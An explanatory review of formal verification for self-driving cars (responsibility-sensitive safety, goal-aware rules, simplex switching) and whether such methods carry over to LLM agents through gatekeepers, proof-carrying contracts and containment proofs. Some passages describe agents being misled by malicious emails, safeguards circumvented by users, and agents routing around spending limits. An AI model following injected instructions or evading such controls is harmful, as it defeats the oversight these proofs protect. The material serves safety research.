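# Whether Verification Methods for Self-Driving Cars Transfer to General-Purpose AI

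## Verifying a machine that contains learned parts

A self-driving car is partly a conventional machine and partly a trained one. Programmers write the code that turns a planned path into steering and braking, and other programmers can read it line by line. The part that finds pedestrians in a camera image is usually a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Any system with at least one part of this kind is a learning-enabled system. For about a decade, computer scientists have tried to extend formal verification to such systems. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine behaves as its designers require, and chip designers already use it routinely.

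People concerned with much more general AI systems, which take instructions in ordinary language and act through whatever software they can reach, have also taken an interest in the same tools. They disagree about whether methods developed for cars can work for these systems, and much of the disagreement is about what must be in place before a proof can begin.

### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification. The environment model, or world model, is a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to what the system does. The specification states precisely, usually in logic, which behaviour is acceptable. A verifier, normally software, checks whether the system meets the specification and returns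 yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the system breaks the specification.

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives an example from ordinary software. Several processes share data and use locks to avoid interfering with one another, and the property to prove is that they never deadlock, with each waiting forever for another. A proof shows that this holds for every user and every order of events. When verifying a device driver, the environment is a model of the operating system around it, while for a self-driving car it is traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings.

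One car following another shows why the specification, the system model and the world model must all be written down. Suppose the specification is that the rear car never touches the front one, and the rear car's software keeps a two-second gap. To check whether that gap is enough, one has to know how quickly the rear car reacts and how hard it brakes, which belong to the system model, and what the front car may do, which belongs to the world model. If the front car can brake no harder than the rear one, two seconds is enough for software that reacts within one second. If the world model also includes the front car hitting a bridge pillar and stopping dead, two seconds is too little at motorway speed. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, call the general difficulty the modeling problem, because a rigorous proof needs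 a rigorous definition of every concept in it, and real vehicles are so complex that these definitions are hard to write.

Carmakers simplify verification by limiting self-driving to an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the automated system. NII Today (2023), the magazine of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, gives the example of Honda's Legend, whose software takes over only in expressway congestion, below 30 km/h. The designers promise nothing outside the domain, so nobody has to model those conditions. The domain itself can still contain a great deal to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter for a car in city traffic at rush hour.

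Testers can run the real car without any model of its insides, but testing gives weaker assurance than proof. A single proof covers every case that the models allow, whereas testers try cases one at a time and, as Wing points out, can never finish if there are infinitely many. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They write that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though at the customary 95 per cent confidence the bound is nearer three per million. Either bound holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

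In monitoring, a program checks a system's behavior against a rule or a prediction while the system runs. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* presents this as a lightweight but rigorous complement to exhaustive verification, and notes that researchers disagree on whether "monitoring" and "runtime verification" mean the same thing. Because a monitor checks only the current run, its designers don't have to reason about every possible run. But its alarm comes late, and helps only if a safe action is still possible.

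### Why a neural network resists proof

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, checked which requirements in the software part of ISO 26262, a prominent safety standard for cars, still make sense for trained components. The standard assumes that developers begin with complete requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and check each stage against the previous one. Trained components don't fit this process in two places.

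The first obstacle to verifying a learned part is that its requirements are missing. Salay and Czarnecki ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People learn such categories at least partly from examples, and any list of necessary and sufficient conditions will miss some pedestrians, such as someone in a wheelchair, in a carnival costume, or half hidden by a van. The training set can't replace the missing definition. A specification can cover an unlimited number of cases, but a training set is finite, may not represent what the car will meet, and tends to have the fewest examples of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

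The other problem is that nobody can read the trained component. Wing compares a deep neural network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. Code inspections and walkthroughs require someone who understands the code, and so does interpreting the output of automated analysis. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method that the standard recommends and estimated how many would still apply. If a component has a specification but an unreadable implementation, about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, compared with 97 per cent of the testing methods. If it has a readable implementation but no specification, roughly half of each still apply. A pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and roughly half of the testing methods apply to it. It is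 unsurprising, then, that developers of learned components mostly test them.

To avoid needing the missing definition, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than of the learned part. Engineers can require a moving vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object without mentioning pedestrians or neural networks. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing such systems, takes this approach. It calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the toolkit instead analyses perception, control and surroundings running together in a loop, against a requirement on the whole system.

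This is a real advance, but it shifts some of the difficulty to measuring distances, which the car does through the same network. Wing cites an experiment in which graffiti on a stop sign led a classifier to report that no stop sign was there. Similarly, if the car's network misses a pedestrian, the car may not keep a safe distance from that person, even if it keeps the correct distance from everything else.

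### Three answers from driving

One response is to prove properties of the rules a car follows rather than of its internal workings. In 2017, researchers at the Israeli company Mobileye proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules such as minimum following distances, with a proof that no collision occurs if the vehicles involved obey them. A later extension, goal-aware RSS, also covers reaching a goal such as a stop on the shoulder. This approach is attractive partly because outsiders can inspect a proof step by step. JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* (2023) argues that accident statistics and simulator tests leave open why a car counts as safe enough and how to explain this to the people who share the road with it. The RSS proof, however, depends on assumptions about other road users.

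In falsification, engineers search for a failure instead of trying to prove that none exists. According to the Stanford AI Lab, methods that exploit a system's internal design do not scale to the large networks in practical use. Treating the system as a black box scales better but gives up formal guarantees. In a typical search, the software varies a simulated scenario, keeps the variants that bring two vehicles closer together, and varies those again. It helps to have a number for how close each run came to violating the specification, which formal languages such as signal temporal logic can provide. Finding a failure proves that the simulated car can fail, but finding none is much weaker evidence that no failures exist.

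The remaining approach accepts that the learned controller may be wrong at any moment and adds a runtime monitor. In the simplex architecture, an advanced but unverified controller drives most of the time, and a switching module hands control to a simple, verified one when the situation becomes critical. Eberhart and colleagues stress that the whole system can be proved safe even if the advanced controller is a black box, because the proof relies on the simple controller, the physics of the vehicle and the switching rule. The proof also requires that a safe simple controller exists, which for a car mostly means one that brakes.

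### The ERATO MMSD project

A single Japanese programme, the HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design Project (ERATO MMSD), worked on all of these methods. Ichiro Hasuo of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo directed it, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded it under a scheme called ERATO. It began in October 2016 and was to run for five and a half years. According to the MTSS Center, Hasuo's present research centre, the project was extended from March 2022 to March 2025, when it ended, and a related commercialisation grant closed with the founding of a company, Imiron.

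According to its website, the ERATO MMSD project originally planned to extend formal methods from software to cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars whose physical motion is controlled by code. Software moves in discrete steps and its properties are either true or false, whereas a car moves continuously and its engineers care about time and probability. The researchers intended to extend existing verification techniques by adding the missing concern to each. The "metamathematics" in the project's title is a general theory of how such extensions work. Krzysztof Czarnecki, co-author of the ISO 26262 study, led the group for industrial application at the University of Waterloo in Canada under a five-year research agreement. The university's *New research agreement advances engineering of safe automotive software* (2018) valued the agreement at $1.4 million. Demonstrations were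 to take place on Waterloo's research car, the Autonomoose.

JST's second interim evaluation, *ERATO蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価②概要書*, reports that soon after the project began, the group recognised the limits of verification with white-box models, which describe a system's structure in full detail. The group added systems whose governing laws are unclear as a major theme, and the safety of automated driving became the centre of its work. This led to an approach that JST's *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design* describes as a "top-down" use of logic. It starts with the safety goal for the whole system and breaks it into smaller assumptions that engineers can check or enforce. The evaluators counted 325 papers and awarded the project an A+, but noted that adoption would depend on standards work still to come.

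### A car and an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending payments. Like a self-driving car, it acts on an environment that responds, so in principle the scheme of system, specification and world model fits it as well as it fits a car. But the three parts are hard to define for an agent.

A car's inputs are more constrained than an agent's. A car receives camera, radar and laser readings of a physical scene, which may be messy but obeys the laws of motion, and the operational design domain rules out many scenes in advance. An agent receives text, which can contain anything, including new instructions. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a monitor for such agents, lists misreading ambiguous instructions among their risks. Some of the text comes from people who want the safeguards to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues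 note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined operating envelope, the risk of a general model is intractable to evaluate because the model has so many applications. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driving and writing one for each use of an AI system.

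A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, while an agent can do whatever its tools allow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, includes botched software deployments, wrong medication advice and unauthorised payments among the possible results. The review defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools. If one of those tools is a programming environment, the possible actions are much harder to list than a car's.

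The time horizon also differs. A rule about following distance has to look ahead only until both cars have stopped, which takes seconds. An agent's task may involve many steps that are harmless individually but together cause serious damage. The order of the steps may also cause harm, as when an agent reads private data before anyone has authenticated the request. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement in their review, and its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences of steps.

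People also roughly agree on what counts as harm in driving, and engineers can quantify it. In one of Khlaaf's examples, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Her example of a hazard from a language model is text that encodes bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups, which has no obvious comparable threshold. She observes that AI researchers define "safety" differently, some as preventing accidents and others as steering a system towards human values. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, but point to theoretical proposals and to definitions for particular contexts. The definitions for driving are not all settled either. Hiroaki Takada, an embedded-systems researcher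 at Nagoya University, told NII Today that the law does not define safe deceleration.

Takada was describing what a car does when its driving system fails, which is where the car has its clearest advantage over general-purpose AI. It can slow down and stop at the edge of the road, which engineers call a minimum risk manoeuvre. This takes some care, since an abrupt halt on an expressway can cause a rear-end collision, but a safe state exists and the car can usually reach it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to LLM agents as a pre-planned response that restricts the agent's plan or calls in a human. Halting is probably enough for an agent that only reads documents, but it may do more harm than continuing when an agent has sent half of a batch of payments or is midway through moving a company's database. The payments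 already sent may also be impossible to reverse.

Verification methods for self-driving cars depend on a bounded domain, a short time horizon, a definition of harm that can be written down and a safe place to stop. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can give assurance about general-purpose AI systems, which may lack all four. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for "guaranteed safe AI", in which researchers build world models, specifications and verifiers for general systems too, and sufficiently dangerous systems are required to carry such guarantees. Critics reply that open-ended systems have neither a definition of safe conduct that can be written down nor a trustworthy model of their surroundings, so a proof would miss the risks that matter. A narrower view is that the methods transfer only to bounded interfaces where engineers can list the possible actions and state the rules,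 such as the point where an agent asks to make a payment or change a file.

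## Proved driving rules and what the proofs assume

Three Mobileye researchers developed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) because they wanted a proof of safety instead of statistical evidence from test driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours. They assumed that the public would accept automated cars only if these were a thousand times safer. To show that level of safety statistically, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again whenever a programmer changed the planning software.

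"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" presents a model for proving that an automated car never causes a collision. The model can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car on a busy motorway can't escape if the cars around it all close in, and the only way to rule this out is not to drive. The paper formalises the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others and may make reasonable assumptions about what others will do. It divides this duty into five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. The first rule leads to a formula for following distance.

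### The minimum following distance

Take two cars in one lane, neither of which ever reverses. The rear car has to stay far enough back to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The formula uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars when the front car starts to brake.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it begins braking.
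- a_max is the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the braking rate that the rear car can always deliver after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

During the response time the rear car may still be speeding up, perhaps because its planner was about to close the gap. In the worst case it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a_max·ρ. A car that brakes from speed v at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the rear car then travels another (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min). The front car, braking at its maximum, travels v_f²/(2·b_max). The cars don't touch if the gap at the start is larger than the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

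d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The maximum with zero is there because the difference is negative when the front car is much faster, and then any gap will do.

This compares the cars' positions only after both have stopped. The proof also has to rule out a collision before they stop, and it does so using the assumption that b_max is greater than b_min. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on. The gap may therefore grow and then shrink, but it can't shrink and then grow, so it is smallest at the start or at the end.

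Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car's guaranteed braking is 4 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.4 m before it brakes, reaching 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore about 43 m. A two-second gap at this speed is 40 m, about 3 m too short.

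Now suppose a wet road cuts the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s². Its braking distance rises to 77 m and the minimum gap to about 62 m. If the car still keeps a gap of 43 m, in the worst case it hits the stationary front car at almost 39 km/h. The earlier proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes the rear car can brake at 4 m/s². The rain probably weakens the front car's braking too. If the front car's maximum fell to 6 m/s², a gap of 54 m would be enough, but the rear car cannot measure the grip of the front car's tyres.

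Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that the parameters may need different values on wet, icy or snowy roads, and that choosing them means trading caution against usefulness. A higher b_max makes it less likely that a real car will brake harder than the proof assumes, but it lengthens the gap. With b_max set to infinity, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example becomes 68 m, which would leave little room for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, though critics doubt that anyone can know the right ones on real roads.

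To extend the argument from one emergency stop to a whole drive, the Mobileye researchers define a "proper response" to a gap that has become too short. The rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. A stationary car that is too close must not set off. The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe state, every proper response brings it back to a safe state or to a standstill without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to whatever comes next.

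With several cars nearby, the software works out an acceleration limit for each one separately and uses the lowest. This method depends on a careful choice of rules. If cars also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car caught between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to speed up and slow down at the same time.

Others have since checked the mathematics by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that the rule for driving along a lane is safe and optimal.

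### Rules that also reach a goal

A car can obey the distance rules at every moment and still fail to get where it needs to go. Suppose it must make an emergency stop on the shoulder, two lanes away. If it only keeps its distance from whatever is nearby, traffic in the next lane may prevent it from changing lanes until it has passed the stopping place. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) developed goal-aware RSS (GA-RSS) for such cases.

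Pulling over involves too many cases to prove reliably by hand, so the group designed a logic for it, differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL). It extends Tony Hoare's 1969 method for proving programs correct. Statements in Hoare's method have the form {A} α {B}, which means that if A is true before program α runs, B is true afterwards. For instance, if x is 2 before a program adds 1 to it, x is 3 afterwards.

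dFHL adds differential equations, so that α can describe a car's continuous motion, and a fourth part, S, which must hold the whole time. The statement {A} α {B} : S means that if the car starts in a state where A is true and carries out manoeuvre α, the manoeuvre comes to an end, B is true at that point, and S was true throughout. In GA-RSS, B is the goal, such as standing at the chosen spot on the shoulder, and S is the requirement to keep the RSS distance. Statements of this kind combine. If one manoeuvre ends in exactly the condition that another needs at its start, the two proofs together are a proof for the whole sequence.

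Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, set out how this works for pulling over. The car is in the first lane behind another vehicle, two more vehicles are in the middle lane, and the shoulder lies beyond. To merge between the two vehicles in the middle lane, the car goes through four sub-scenarios:

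1. It adjusts its speed and position until it has a safe gap to both vehicles and matches the speed of the leading one.
2. It changes to the middle lane.
3. It changes to the shoulder.
4. It stops at the target.

The derivation starts from the last of these. To stop at the target, the car cruises for a while and then brakes at b_min, which works if the remaining distance is at least v²/(2·b_min). For a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², that is 50 m. With 100 m to go, the car would cruise for 2.5 seconds and brake for 5. The move to the shoulder must therefore leave at least the braking distance. Its starting condition also requires the car to be no faster than the vehicle ahead of it in the middle lane and at least the RSS distance behind it. The combined condition becomes part of what the previous lane change must achieve, and so on back to the start.

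The first sub-scenario has four possible responses, including accelerating past the trailing vehicle and slowing to match the leading one. A separate branch covers letting the trailing vehicle pass and merging behind it. Each route to the shoulder has its own starting condition. The final rule requires that at least one of these conditions be true at all times, and that the car carry out the corresponding sequence when it has to. The car therefore acts before it loses its last way to reach the shoulder, which a rule about distances alone cannot ensure.

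Hasuo and colleagues tested the rules by using them to supervise an existing planner, and concluded that GA-RSS was effective both in avoiding collisions and in reaching the goal. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, compares the planner alone, the planner with the original RSS rule, and the planner with GA-RSS in two pull-over situations. In the first, the planner alone cut in dangerously, and the car with the original rule never reached the shoulder. The GA-RSS car braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped where it should. In the second, all three versions arrived safely, but the first two were slow, while the GA-RSS car drove more boldly, accelerating and merging in front. This is good evidence that goal-aware rules can change the outcome, but two situations are too few to show how often they would.

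The GA-RSS proof for pulling over also assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, which real drivers often don't. Eberhart and colleagues therefore added a fallback to the original RSS rule, which guarantees only that the car does not hit anything, and simulated another vehicle braking. In one run, the car was doing 14 m/s and the others 10 m/s, with the stopping place 180 m ahead. The car had started to accelerate to merge when the leading vehicle in the middle lane braked for half a second. The car gave up the manoeuvre and braked in its own lane, then tried again and reached the shoulder. When the stopping place was 120 m ahead and the other vehicle braked for two seconds, the car merged further back instead. There were no collisions in any of the simulations. The car reached its goal in all those where no other vehicle braked, but there was no proof that it would do so when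 one did.

Somebody has to derive a rule for each driving scenario. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) estimates that a complex scenario takes a few weeks, and Hasuo's later estimate is about one person-month. Countries with different traffic laws and customs will need different rules. But a proved rule stays proved and doesn't depend on the make of the car, so the collection of proved rules can only grow.

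### From the rule to the control software

The GA-RSS derivation treats a manoeuvre as continuous motion, but a car's computer makes decisions at intervals. Kobayashi and colleagues examined this difference for the last two sub-scenarios of pulling over, using a method called Event-B. In Event-B, engineers start with a very abstract model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model is consistent with the old one. Their first model contains only the car's position and speed and the limits on both. The second adds the planner, the safe controller and the program that chooses between them, and the third adds the exact times for cruising and braking.

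The planner may stay in charge only if the rule would still hold after two full control cycles of maximum acceleration, a condition found while working on the proofs. Checking that the rule holds now isn't enough, because the planner might accelerate as hard as possible until the next check. A programmer could easily get the number of cycles wrong by one.

The study also shows how much work remains before such a proof applies to a real car. The researchers had to complete every proof by hand because the tool's automatic provers handle real numbers poorly. They left out sensing errors, and their distance formula doesn't include response time. For the two cars in the earlier example, the formula gives 25 m instead of 43 m, although looking two cycles ahead makes up some of the difference.

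### Intersections

A rule proved for one scenario may be useless in another. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which the autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS library was supervising it. The library was essentially using the following-distance rule, which does not cover crossing traffic.

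They set out to derive a rule for one such case, in which traffic drives on the left and a car is turning right across the path of an oncoming vehicle while both have a green light. The only response they consider is for the turning car to brake as hard as it can, which is not always safe because the car may stop in the other vehicle's path. The oncoming driver may speed up, slow down or cruise, but once the driver sees the turning car in the area where the two paths cross, the driver must brake after a response time.

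Events can happen in many orders, depending on which vehicle enters the crossing area first and where each one stops. The researchers describe each vehicle's position, speed and reaction timer in separate small diagrams, six in all, and software combines them. An algorithm then works backwards from the states in which both vehicles occupy the crossing area and calculates a starting condition that rules out all of those states. The calculation took a couple of minutes, with some simple hints from the researchers.

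To test the condition, they simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight different accelerations for the oncoming vehicle, for a total of 23,328 runs. The condition held in 2,296 combinations, and none of these led to a collision. It did not hold in the other 620, of which 558 led to a collision in at least one of the eight runs and 62 did not.

The absence of collisions mainly confirms that the software worked correctly, since the simulated driver braked on seeing the car, just as the proof assumes. The 62 false alarms are more informative, because any rule can be made safe by forbidding nearly everything, and only a tenth of the situations this rule rejected were false alarms. The true share may be even lower, because the oncoming vehicle held a constant acceleration until it had to brake, and a less regular driver might have caused a collision in some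 of the 62. Some rejected situations may also be safe with a different response, such as accelerating out of the way.

### Why nobody has to verify the planner

No neural network appears in any of these proofs. Haydon and colleagues explain that RSS divides the claim that traffic is safe into two parts: a lemma that there is no collision if all vehicles obey the rules, and an assumption that they do obey them. Mathematicians prove the lemma, and the vehicles' inner workings matter only to the assumption.

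In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) defines a car as obeying the driving rules if, at every moment, either some rule's condition is true or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while that rule's condition was true. He proves that such a car does not collide if each rule is safe. The definition concerns only the car's movements, so if a neural network and a hand-written program drive the same path at the same speeds, either both comply or neither does.

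The formula already accounts for uncertainty about what the planner will do by assuming that the car accelerates as hard as possible throughout the response time. In the earlier example, a car certain to hold its speed until it braked would need a gap of only 35 m, so about 8 m of the 43 m gap comes from treating the planner as a black box.

The car must still comply with the rules, and Hasuo considers compliance very hard to prove for a real controller that relies heavily on numerical optimisation and machine learning. Engineers can instead enforce it with the simplex architecture, which switches to a proper response when the condition is about to fail. In the simulations by Eberhart and colleagues, the planner was a research prototype from Mazda that generated many short candidate paths and picked the one with the best score. It was not a neural network, but the safety argument would be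 the same for a learned planner.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole car. Where no rule covers the situation, the planner drives without a guarantee. The switching still depends on distances and speeds that usually come from a neural network.

### What the proofs take as given

All these proofs assume correct sensing, known braking limits and reasonable behaviour by other road users. An LLM agent would need an equivalent of each assumption, and some equivalents are much more likely to be achievable than others.

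The following-distance formula assumes that the car senses the gap and the speeds correctly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding safety margins for measurement error, so if the measured gap may be wrong by up to two metres, engineers can add two metres. A margin doesn't help if the network fails to detect the other car. To address missed detections, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent systems to detect every object. Since both would have to fail together, they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing, compared with a billion hours for testing without such a model. The estimate assumes that the failures are independent, but thick fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

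This assumption partly carries over to LLM agents. A program that checks an agent's payments can read an account balance directly from the bank's database, without the measurement error that a car's sensors have. But it may also need to know whether an invoice is genuine, or whether the person who emailed a transfer request had the authority to make it. Nobody can put an error bound on those judgments, and the sender may have chosen the words to deceive. A second model would not necessarily help, because the same text might fool both.

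Of the assumptions in these proofs, known braking limits have the closest counterpart in general-purpose AI. At a given speed, a car's braking limits and response time determine how far it travels between the first sign of danger and a standstill. Engineers can build comparable limits into the software around an agent. If a payment service releases at most 1,000 euros in any minute, and cutting off the agent takes no more than a minute, then no more than 1,000 euros can leave after the alarm. This limit is more dependable than a car's braking limits because engineers set it, whereas braking also depends on conditions such as rain. But it works only if all the money has to go through that service. An agent that can run arbitrary code may find another way to spend, and engineers would then have no known limit to use in the calculation.

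The assumption about other people is the hardest to carry over. The following-distance proof assumes that the driver in front never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. The intersection proof assumes that the oncoming driver brakes for a car in the way. Haydon and colleagues also assume that pedestrians obey rules, though very mild ones, such as not jumping onto a motorway. These assumptions are fair on the whole, since nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash and the law punishes recklessness. When someone does break a rule, the proof still helps establish who was at fault. Hasuo regards this as a main benefit of RSS, because carmakers currently don't know where their liability ends.

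Inside a single company, engineers can require the other programs an agent deals with to follow agreed rules, much as RSS does with cars. Strangers on the internet have made no such agreement, and some break the rules for a living. A proof that a payments agent is safe if everyone who writes to it is honest would not cover fraud, which is probably its owner's main worry. The proof might still show that the fraudster was to blame, but establishing blame would not recover the money.

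## The case that driving methods extend to general AI

RSS proofs hold for any planner because they don't depend on how it works internally. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) want the same property for AI in general. They would require a safety proof before a powerful AI system could act on the world, but leave open how the system itself works. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a radical version, calling it the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in 2024 with a broader framework. Its 17 authors included Seshia and Wing, who had both worked on verifying learned components, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

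### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce. They set three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows.
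3. The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where feasible it allows for more than can really happen.

An appendix states this mathematically. A policy π is the system's way of choosing an action, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and a verifier V calculates that number or a range for it. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within a permitted range. For example, the number might be the probability of a collision during a trip, and the permitted range might be anything up to one in a million. A verifier that returns a range from zero to one in ten million shows that the car qualifies.

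The world model returns a set of distributions because modellers often can't put a probability on what other people will do. For example, nobody knows how likely the driver in front is to brake at 8 m/s². The model can instead include every braking rate up to that limit, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of them. The following-distance proof works this way, so RSS fits the definition as a simple case in which the probability of a collision is zero, provided its assumptions hold.

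Transfer is plausible because the definition sets no conditions on how the AI system was built or what goals it has. If the proof doesn't depend on the planner being a driving program, the planner could also be a language model.

### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, calls this kind of safeguard a gatekeeper. The AI system has to supply a proof certificate, which contains enough information for a simple program to confirm that a claim is true. If the program accepts the certificate, the system may act. In the plan, a certificate covers a whole AI system before anyone deploys it. It shows that, for every starting condition in a large family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most a chosen percentage.

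The scheme works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines long. People can read that much code and confirm that it is correct. An AI system can then write both a program and its safety proof, however long and obscure, provided it doesn't write the checker. The idea goes back to George Necula's proof-carrying code of the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

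Other designs check each action separately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each time the agent requests a tool, it must submit a proof that the contract will still hold whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock determines what must be proved, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

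In the paper's illustrative session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating, which makes the statement the agent must prove false. The agent asks for a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. It then finds another hotel with an 8 and books a night there for 900 euros. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that too. The Airlock only checks proofs, so it blocks both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

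Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the advantage of this with a car. A crash is easy to recognise as an unsafe state, but it is much harder to list in advance every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one. For GA-RSS, researchers do this work by hand, which takes weeks for a complex scenario. With a gatekeeper, the agent does the work for one action at a time. An AI travel agent can wait for a new proof before each action, but a car that makes several decisions a second probably couldn't.

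The family still has to trust the Airlock. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove that software of this kind enforces its policy whatever action the AI returns. The proof assumes the AI may return any action, much as RSS assumes the planner may accelerate as hard as possible throughout the response time. Moon and Varshney carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building LLM agents. The proof covers only effects that pass through the framework, so a flaw in the operating system could still let something out. It also doesn't cover whether the agent tells the truth.

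Checking actions one at a time doesn't rule out a harmful sequence unless the conditions carry over from one action to the next. The travel contract does this for money by keeping a running total. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a more general method that requires each step to start in exactly the state where the previous one ended, much as GA-RSS joins the stages of pulling over.

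### The self-driving example

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, including a self-driving car. The car must meet a full specification in the scenarios its designers have listed, and a smaller core specification everywhere else.

The full specification is a rulebook, a set of ranked rules that each assign a value to a stretch of driving. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI* with co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, Goldhaber gave an example that shows why the rules need a ranking: a car should hardly ever cross a double yellow line, but it should do so to avoid a person in the road. Suppose that avoiding people ranks first, staying behind the line second and passenger comfort third. If one path hits someone and another crosses the line, the car crosses the line. If neither path hits anyone, the car takes the one that better follows the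 line rule, and comfort matters only if the paths are still equal. RSS avoids such conflicts by using rules that never require a car to speed up and slow down at once, whereas a rulebook allows rules to conflict and sets their priority in advance.

The world model is a set of scenarios. Each includes models of the car's other components, the behavior of nearby people and vehicles, the road layout, the time of day, the weather, and what the humans involved want. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of this to be probabilistic, with experts writing some parts and software learning others from data. RSS needs far less, mainly limits on how hard cars brake and accelerate. The larger model would support more ambitious guarantees, such as a bound on the accident rate, but it contains more that could be wrong.

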